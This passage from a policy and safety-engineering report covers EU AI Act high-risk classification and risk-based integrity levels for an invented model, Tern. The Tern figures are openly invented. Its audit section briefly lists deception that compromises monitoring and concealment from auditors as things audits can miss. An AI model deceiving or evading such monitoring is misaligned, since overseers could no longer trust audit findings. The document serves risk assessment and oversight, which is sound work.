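The draft requires limits to be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". Many current products would fail this requirement. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) observes that many providers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Slaughter and May, another law firm, suggests such providers may want to revisit their sales materials and terms of use.

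It is less clear whether the third company must also stop its assistant from ranking applicants. Paragraph 12 lists only documents, so consistent wording might be enough. But the law firm William Fry warns that contractual exclusions will not protect providers without "coherent operational substance".

### Adding a human reviewer does not lower the category

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by requiring a person to approve every result. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

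Human involvement matters only for an exemption known as the filter. A system with a listed use can escape the category if it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, without materially changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
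- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends a decision in a particular case does more than preparation. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. DLA Piper adds that providers who rely on the filter must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database.

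The draft makes the four conditions exhaustive and allows no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, so evidence that the system rarely makes mistakes doesn't count. An assistant that ranked applicants almost perfectly would stay in the same category as one that ranked them at random. The filter also seems of little use to a general-purpose assistant, because its provider sells it for far more than one narrow task.

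The draft gives no credit for a human reviewer, which fits the poor results of the experiments on human review. But this applies even to an integrator who plants errors and shows that their staff catch nearly all of them. Those results could help the integrator meet the draft's oversight requirement, but not leave the category. MIL-STD-882E is more flexible because it gives credit for independent safeguards.

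The draft also treats several AI systems, including agents that work together, as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could split the ranking of applicants among five programs and call each one procedural. IEC 61508 likewise grades the whole safety function rather than its parts.

### Who decides what an assistant is for?

DLA Piper says the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose assistant. On this reading, a company that buys such an assistant and chooses to screen applicants with it defines that purpose and may take on the provider's duties. Those duties would then fall to the party that knows the operational context.

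The Act's wording counts against this reading because it defines the intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". DLA Piper also concedes that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this presumption may be hard to rebut.

Article 25, which moves duties along the supply chain, better supports DLA Piper's result. A customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or repurpose a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then normally give the new one information and technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

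Paragraph 12 could mean that the rule on changed purposes would rarely apply. If an assistant's purpose includes recruitment by default, a customer who uses it to screen applicants hasn't changed its purpose, so the duties would stay with the original provider. If the provider had properly excluded recruitment, the same customer would have changed the purpose and would take on the duties. Who must do the safety work would then depend on how well the provider wrote its exclusions.

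### An idea the lawmakers had dropped

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, proposed a similar default in December 2022. Under its text, general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, in a form that the Commission would adapt later. A provider could have avoided these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in good faith, unless it had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse would have had to act against it.

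In late 2023, during negotiations with the European Parliament, the Council's presidency moved to a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models (large models that others build on) and heavier duties for the most capable. The final Act followed that approach in its separate chapter on general-purpose models. It has no general rule that a system is high-risk because someone might use it for a high-risk purpose.

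This history supports the critics of paragraph 12. In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues that the draft turns a test of purpose into a test of capability, because no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. BSA says the Commission should not make such a fundamental change through guidance.

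BSA overstates what the draft requires. Paragraph 12 applies to a system that the provider presents as broadly applicable without consistent limits. Feasible and foreseeable uses strengthen the high-risk presumption, but a capable system with well-defined limits does not become high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence on these uses, but the presumption would remain because the previous sentence establishes it.

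BSA's complaint about components has more support in the text. Under paragraph 90, a system that performs only a procedural task loses its exemption once it forms part of a larger high-risk system. A company that sells a program for sorting documents could therefore have its product classed as high-risk because of what someone else built around it. Functional safety engineers would make whoever built the larger system responsible for analysing it, and BSA says Article 25 requires the same.

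In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA asked for examples of contracts and documents that limit high-risk uses "consistently" enough. Providers would need such examples to follow the rule. BSA also proposed that a system should fall outside the category if its provider clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Almost any supplier could make that statement, so the default would rarely apply.

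The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) raises a different problem in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to place a use within that purpose. The two can be reconciled if a foreseeable use counts as intended until the provider excludes it, and as misuse afterwards. How a use is classified would then depend heavily on the exclusion, so the lack of sample wording is a serious gap.

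Both businesses and a civil-society group have criticised the draft. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe expects several of the draft's examples to lead to inconsistent application of the law.

The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final text since. BSA was still asking for changes in September, so paragraph 12 could still be changed or removed. Even a final version would not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, which leaves some time to settle the matter.

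### When a high default is worth its cost

None of the four defaults comes with a calculation of how much doubt justifies the higher level. A simple rule from decision theory can supply one. Let *p* be the chance that the high level is right, *C* the cost of needless rigour, and *L* the loss from too little rigour. Choosing the high level wastes *C* if it turns out to be unnecessary, so the expected waste is (1 − *p*)*C*. Choosing the low level has an expected loss of *pL*. The high level is the better default if

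*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

Suppose needless rigour costs 10 million euros and too little rigour costs one billion. The high level is then justified if the chance that the model needs it is above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. A developer who puts that chance at 3% should therefore start at the high level, even though the extra rigour will probably be unnecessary.

The result depends on what goes into *C* and *L*. *L* should include only harm that the stricter work would have prevented, minus the cost of that work. *C* should include any benefits that people lose while a useful product waits for unnecessary checks. The figures below are invented.

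| Situation | *C* (millions) | *L* (millions) | Default high if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The stricter work would prevent only about a tenth of the harm | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Needless delay also costs users 200 million in lost benefits | 210 | 1,000 | 17% |
| The supplier counts only the hundredth of the loss that it would pay itself | 10 | 10 | 50% |

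The second row matters for language models because many techniques that the standards prescribe at high levels don't work on learned behaviour. Extra rigour is harder to justify when it prevents little of the harm, even if the harm is severe. The last row shows why suppliers should not choose the default themselves. A supplier that ignores most of the harm to other people will accept a much larger chance of being wrong.

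A high default also gives suppliers a reason to investigate further. With *p* at 5%, a supplier at the high level expects to waste 9.5 million, so it would gain from any analysis that settled the question for less. With a low default, the expected loss is 50 million, but most of it falls on others, so the supplier may prefer not to investigate.

Defaulting to a high level works best when the supplier can obtain the missing facts. A device maker can analyse their own device, and Anthropic could run more tests on Opus 4. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't learn from testing that a hospital in another country will connect it to a pump. For facts like that, the default should put pressure on the integrator. One way is to apply the developer's level only to the model itself and have each integrator start at a high level until they have analysed their own use.

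### What over-rating costs

The rule considers one decision at a time and treats *C* as fixed. Both simplifications fail when a regulator applies a low threshold to a whole market. Suppose a model has 200 customers and each independently has a 1% chance of using it in a way that needs the high level. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

so a single default for the release will almost always be high. As with the worst foreseeable use, integrators then can't use the level to choose between models.

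Rating every system high by default can also make the dangerous ones less safe. Suppose 25 of 500 systems need thorough review, and there are enough qualified reviewers for 50. If all 500 are rated high and the reviewers choose at random, they will reach only two or three of the 25 on average. If a crude screen first cuts the 500 to 100, they will reach ten on average, even if the screen wrongly discards five of the dangerous systems. A default that sorts systems imperfectly can therefore do more good than one that never gives a dangerous system a low rating.

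Much of the cost of documentation and data checks doesn't depend on how many customers a supplier has, so 10 million euros might be a minor expense for a large company but more than a small one earns. DIHK reports that many small and medium-sized companies fear they lack the resources and expertise to comply, and that the high-risk label alone may discourage firms from using a system. It also warns that providers may need expensive outside assessments if they have no harmonised standards to follow. According to European Parliament Research, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

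DIHK proposes free templates, and penalties only for companies that deliberately misrepresent their systems. Templates would lower *C* for everyone. Limiting penalties to deliberate misrepresentation is riskier, because a careless supplier could misclassify a system without penalty. A small company with a narrow product can avoid paragraph 12 more easily, by describing exactly what the product does. The burden is heavier for a small company that wants to compete with the large general-purpose assistants.

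Exclusions are easy to write, and a supplier can gain a lot from them. In the example above, a supplier saves 10 million euros by keeping its assistant out of the high-risk category, and under Article 25 a clear exclusion can also free it from having to help customers who ignore the exclusion. The supplier therefore has a strong incentive to exclude recruitment clearly in its terms, even if it expects customers to rank applicants anyway. The Commission's test catches suppliers whose advertising contradicts their terms, but it may miss one that leaves recruitment out of its advertising because customers already know what the assistant can do.

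A regulator could ask for evidence that the exclusion works. A supplier that runs its own service can sample conversations, count how many fall under an excluded use, and block or warn the accounts responsible. If 20 out of 10,000 sampled conversations involved ranking job applicants, a service with a billion conversations a month would handle about two million of that kind, even if its terms of service prohibited them. The Council's 2022 text included a related requirement that providers act on misuse they learned about. Suppliers of downloadable models can't take such a sample, so their exclusions would rest only on their stated terms and deserve less credit.

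## A worked assignment for one hypothetical model

The model below is invented, and no standard endorses the four-level scale or the numbers used here. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), a standard for organisations that define integrity levels, permits them only in areas with a substantial, well-understood body of experience. General-purpose models hardly meet that condition yet. The example shows the order of the work and the arithmetic, but its inputs are not suitable for reuse.

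The model is called Tern. Its developer sells it through a public chat service, which handles 10 million conversations a day, and through a programming interface that lets other companies build it into their products. Both use the same weights with different instructions and filters. An analyst considers four uses: drafting letters, advising on medicine doses, writing code for industrial controllers (the small computers that run presses, conveyors and similar machines) and helping someone make a biological weapon.

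### Severity

The analyst borrows the four hazard severity categories in the appendix to Khlaaf's paper. Khlaaf credits them to MIL-STD-882E and to an OpenAI framework that she had helped write, described by Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. In shortened form, they are:

| Category | Harm to people | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
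| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or "direct harm" | Significant loss of systems or assets; irreversible, significant environmental damage |
| Critical | Mental or physical harm through incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination; serious errors affecting many people | Considerable loss of assets; significant but reversible environmental damage |
| Major | Injury, or serious errors affecting a few people | Moderate loss of assets; reversible environmental damage |
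| Minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm | Negligible loss of assets; minimal environmental damage |

The top category is too wide. The 2022 framework defines direct harm to include any risk of physical or emotional injury, so if the definition is read literally, even a bruise is catastrophic. For harm to people, Tern's analyst therefore counts only death and permanent total disability as catastrophic.

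The category also does not distinguish one death from an epidemic. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six harm levels that start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The analyst keeps Khlaaf's categories but writes the possible death toll beside them.

Three of Tern's four uses have catastrophic severity, because a wrong dose, a faulty press or a weapon can each kill. The fourth, drafting letters, has minor severity. Because the first three have the same severity, we have to distinguish them by exposure and barriers.

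### From exposure to a level

The developer decides to tolerate one million minor harms a year, such as missed appointments, from letters, one death a year from medicine advice, and one death a year from controller code. For each of the three, the exposure formula gives the permitted rate of dangerous outputs by dividing the tolerated harms by the number of hazardous uses and by the chance that a dangerous output leads to harm.

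A permitted rate of 1 in 100 or higher gives L1. Below that, a rate of at least 1 in 1,000 gives L2, at least 1 in 10,000 gives L3, and anything lower gives L4. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend estimating in tenfold bands where data are scarce, because more precise figures would be guesses.

The analyst assumes 400 million letters a year and a 1% chance that a wrong detail causes minor harm. The permitted error rate is one letter in four, which gives L1. Customers would stop using Tern at a much lower error rate, but that is a quality concern rather than a safety one.

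For medicines, suppose one chat in 1,000 asks about a dose that could kill if Tern got it wrong. That makes 3.65 million hazardous uses a year. Suppose also that one dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a death. No pharmacist stands between the chat service and its users, so the analyst credits no barrier:

1 ÷ (3,650,000 × 0.001) = 1 in 3,650

This gives L3. The hazard is realistic. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a product made for clinicians, gave a dangerously high dose. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research in which general models also made dangerous dosing errors, although the company behind that research sells a competing tool.

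For controller code, customers of the programming interface install two million generated programs a year on machines that could kill someone. A dangerous defect would do so one time in 100 if nothing intervened. The analyst credits two barriers, each of which stops nine dangerous defects in ten: an engineer who reviews and tests each program, and a separate safety circuit that the program cannot change. If they fail independently, the permitted rate is

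1 ÷ (2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 1 in 200

which gives L2.

The same arithmetic is impractical for biology. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a weapon with Tern's help, and a successful attack would kill 40,000. Limiting the average to one death a year would allow one success in four million attempts, and demonstrating that rate would take 12 million trials, so the analyst uses a capability threshold instead. If tests rule out that Tern gives meaningful help, the level is still L2, because testers can miss things. If they can't rule it out, the level is L4. Tern's tests have ruled it out, so its level for biology is L2.

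| Use | Severity | Hazardous uses a year | Credited barriers | Level | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters (both products) | Minor | 400 million | None | L1 | No letter has grave consequences, as an eviction notice might |
| Medicine doses (chat) | Catastrophic, one death at a time | 3.65 million | None | L3 | One dangerous answer in 1,000 leads to a death |
| Controller code (interface) | Catastrophic, one or a few deaths | 2 million | Engineer's review; separate safety circuit | L2 | Reviewers catch nine dangerous defects in ten |
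| Biological misuse (both products) | Catastrophic, perhaps 40,000 deaths | 100 serious attempts | None | L2 | The testers drew out everything Tern can do |

The medicine result is sensitive to the estimated chance that a dangerous answer leads to a death. If that chance were 1 in 300, the permitted rate would fall to about 1 in 12,000 and the level would rise to L4. Nobody has measured the chance, and the estimate could easily be wrong by that much.

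### Levels for the two products

The chat service forbids controller code because the developer can't require its users to have a reviewer or a safety circuit. A filter blocks most such requests. The developer estimates from sampled conversations that users still install 2,000 of these programs a year. That number permits one dangerous defect in 20 programs, which gives L1. But the sample covers only what people asked for, so the developer is guessing how many of them installed the code.

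| Harm category | Public chat service | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | L1 | L1 |
| Medicine doses | L3 | Not assessed, so the default applies |
| Controller code | L1, with the exclusion enforced | L2, with both barriers |
| Biological misuse | L2 | L2 |
| Any other use | L3 until the developer has analysed it | L3, or L4 if the output acts on a person or machine with nobody in between |

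The shared weights are assigned L3, the strictest level among the assessed uses. The default for the interface applies to each integrator, not to the release.

A company that buys access to the interface would receive a statement like this one:

> We rate Tern 3.1, with the instructions, settings and filters we supply, L1 for drafting letters and L2 for writing code for industrial controllers. The controller rating holds only if an engineer reviews and tests every program before installation, if your own trials with planted defects show that reviewers catch at least nine dangerous defects in ten, and if a separate safety circuit, which the program cannot change, can stop the machine. Our tests found no meaningful help with biological weapons (L2). We have not assessed any other use, including advice on medicines. Such a use starts at L3, or at L4 if the output acts on a person or machine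 with nobody in between, and stays there until your own hazard analysis supports a different level. All ratings lapse if you retrain Tern or change its instructions, or if we release a new version. The controller rating also lapses if our customers together install more than 10 million programs a year, so we need you to report your total every quarter. We also need you to report any dangerous output within two days.

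The figure of 10 million comes from the formula. At that volume the permitted rate reaches 1 in 1,000, the edge of L2.

### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Letters | Medicine doses (chat) | Controller code (interface) | Controller code (chat) | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L1 | L3 | L2 | L1 | L2 |
| Ten times the traffic | L1 | **L4** | **L3** | **L2** | L2 |
| The exclusion cannot be enforced | L1 | L3 | L2 | **L3** | L2 |
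| No human review | L1 | L3 | **L3** | L1 | L2 |
| Biological capability not ruled out | L1 | L3 | L2 | L1 | **L4** |

If traffic grows tenfold, three of the levels rise by one step. Letters stay at L1 because their permitted rate falls but is still within the L1 range. The biology level doesn't change either, which is a weakness of the rule, because more users probably means more people with bad intentions.

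The developer estimates that if the filter on controller code stopped working, chat users would install 200,000 programs a year without either barrier. The permitted rate would then drop from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. The difference of two integrity levels comes entirely from enforcement, because the wording of the exclusion is the same in both cases.

Removing human review affects only the use whose assessment relied on it. Weak review has much the same effect as no review. In a test by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of hidden defects. At that rate, the permitted figure for controller code would be about 1 in 1,200, which is already L3.

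The last change has a precedent in OpenAI's 2022 analysis of Codex, an early code-writing model. Khlaaf and colleagues considered whether Codex might help malicious groups build weapons systems. They rated this risk catastrophic but "improbable", because Codex could then handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Under their decision rule, managers could accept such a risk after a review. One step up in probability would have required a decision by upper management, and two steps would have meant stopping operations. Because the rating depended on Codex's limits, it might not hold for a more capable successor, even if the hazard were the same.

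Changes can also combine. With ten times the traffic and no review, controller code through the interface goes from L2 to L4.

### Evidence for each level

Because the lists of techniques for each SIL suit machine learning poorly, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes using assurance cases instead, a category that includes safety cases. The invented table below therefore lists what the developer has to show, but not how to show it. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it, as in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a certification proposal with four criticality levels.

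| Level | Trials without a dangerous output | Further evidence, added to that of the level below |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 300 | A written list of assumptions; the developer's own test results |
| L2 | 3,000 | Planted-error trials for every credited barrier; a hazard analysis checked by someone outside the project |
| L3 | 30,000 | Separate trials for groups at special risk; monitoring for harm in service; a full assurance case |
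| L4 | Three divided by the permitted rate | Release in stages; a protective measure that works even if the model fails completely |

The first three trial counts give 95% confidence that the model meets the strictest rate in its band, provided the trials are independent and representative. For biology, the developer would instead have experts test the model with its safeguards off. At L4, the developer would also limit access to vetted users, continually test whether the safeguards can be bypassed, and strongly protect the weights.

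Tern may not be able to meet L3, the level assigned to its medicine advice. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a study called NOHARM, which tested models on 100 clinical cases against a benchmark set by 29 physicians. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 24.5% of the responses could have caused severe harm. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports another test, in which a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic".

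Neither test measured fatal dosing errors in ordinary use, and NOHARM's best performer, GPT-5.5, is no longer among the strongest models. Still, 8.9% is more than 300 times Tern's permitted rate of 1 in 3,650. Unless Tern did far better in its own trials, its developer would have to stop it from advising on dangerous doses, or have a conventional program show the dose from the official leaflet.

### AI Assurance Levels grade the auditor's confidence

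Someone also has to check the developer's evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Length and access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through a programming interface and a little internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Available |
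| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million a year | Possibly early 2027 |
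| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million a year | Possibly late 2027 |

These levels describe how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, whatever it is. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors could find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Conversely, a harmless letter-writing tool might only ever get an AAL-1 audit. AAL-3 therefore does not mean "low risk", and it is not the counterpart of L3.

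An explicit rule has to connect the two scales. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE principle, each level of risk requires a different degree of confidence. For Tern, the developer could require no outside audit at L1, AAL-1 at L2, AAL-2 at L3 and AAL-3 at L4. No level in the example corresponds to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues have in mind for purposes such as verifying agreements between the United States and China.

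Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult when they wrote, and expected it in 2027 only if companies and funders invested heavily. A developer with an L4 use may therefore find nobody able to audit it to AAL-3, the required standard. The developer would then have to add barriers until the integrity level falls, or withhold the use.

The two scales also grade different things. An integrity level applies to one category of harm in one product, while audits above AAL-1 increasingly cover the whole company. The developer should therefore ask the auditors for a finding on the specific claim, for example that Tern gives dangerous dose advice less than once in 3,650 hazardous questions. A general finding that the company follows its safety policy wouldn't establish that claim.

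Audit findings also expire. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, because jailbreaks, prompting methods and the models themselves keep changing. Evidence about who may approve or stop a release lasts much longer. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a four-month audit of one version could finish after its successor is released. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, which is why Tern's statement lists the events that end its ratings.

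### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who receives an assignment like Tern's should be suspicious if any of the following is true:

- Nobody can name the tolerable number of harms, or who chose it. Without that number, the level is an opinion about how dangerous the model feels.
- The document gives one level for "the model" without naming a version, a product or a category of harm.
- A result lies close to the edge of its band, and the analyst hasn't worked out how large an error would move it.
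- The developer excludes a use but has no estimate of how often people do it anyway. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that leaving out the effect of use beyond the stated scope can lead to overestimating safety.
- A safeguard was running during the tests and also appears in the list of credited barriers.
- A control has lowered the severity when it could only have changed the probability. In OpenAI's 2022 table, measures such as limiting the rate of requests moved the weapons hazard from catastrophic to major, while its probability stayed at "improbable". It is hard to see why a weapon would be less deadly because its makers had to wait longer for the code.
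- The analyst credits human review without a trial in which the actual reviewers looked for planted errors.
- A language model drafted the ratings, and no engineer has rated the hazards independently. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark of 3,000 cases based on ISO 26262, found a clear gap between models' ability to describe hazards and their ability to rate the risk by the standard's rules. A convincing list of hazards is therefore no reason to trust the levels beside it.
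- The developer offers an audit's AAL as proof that the risk is low.
- Traffic has grown, or the developer has released a new version, and the levels still carry their original date.
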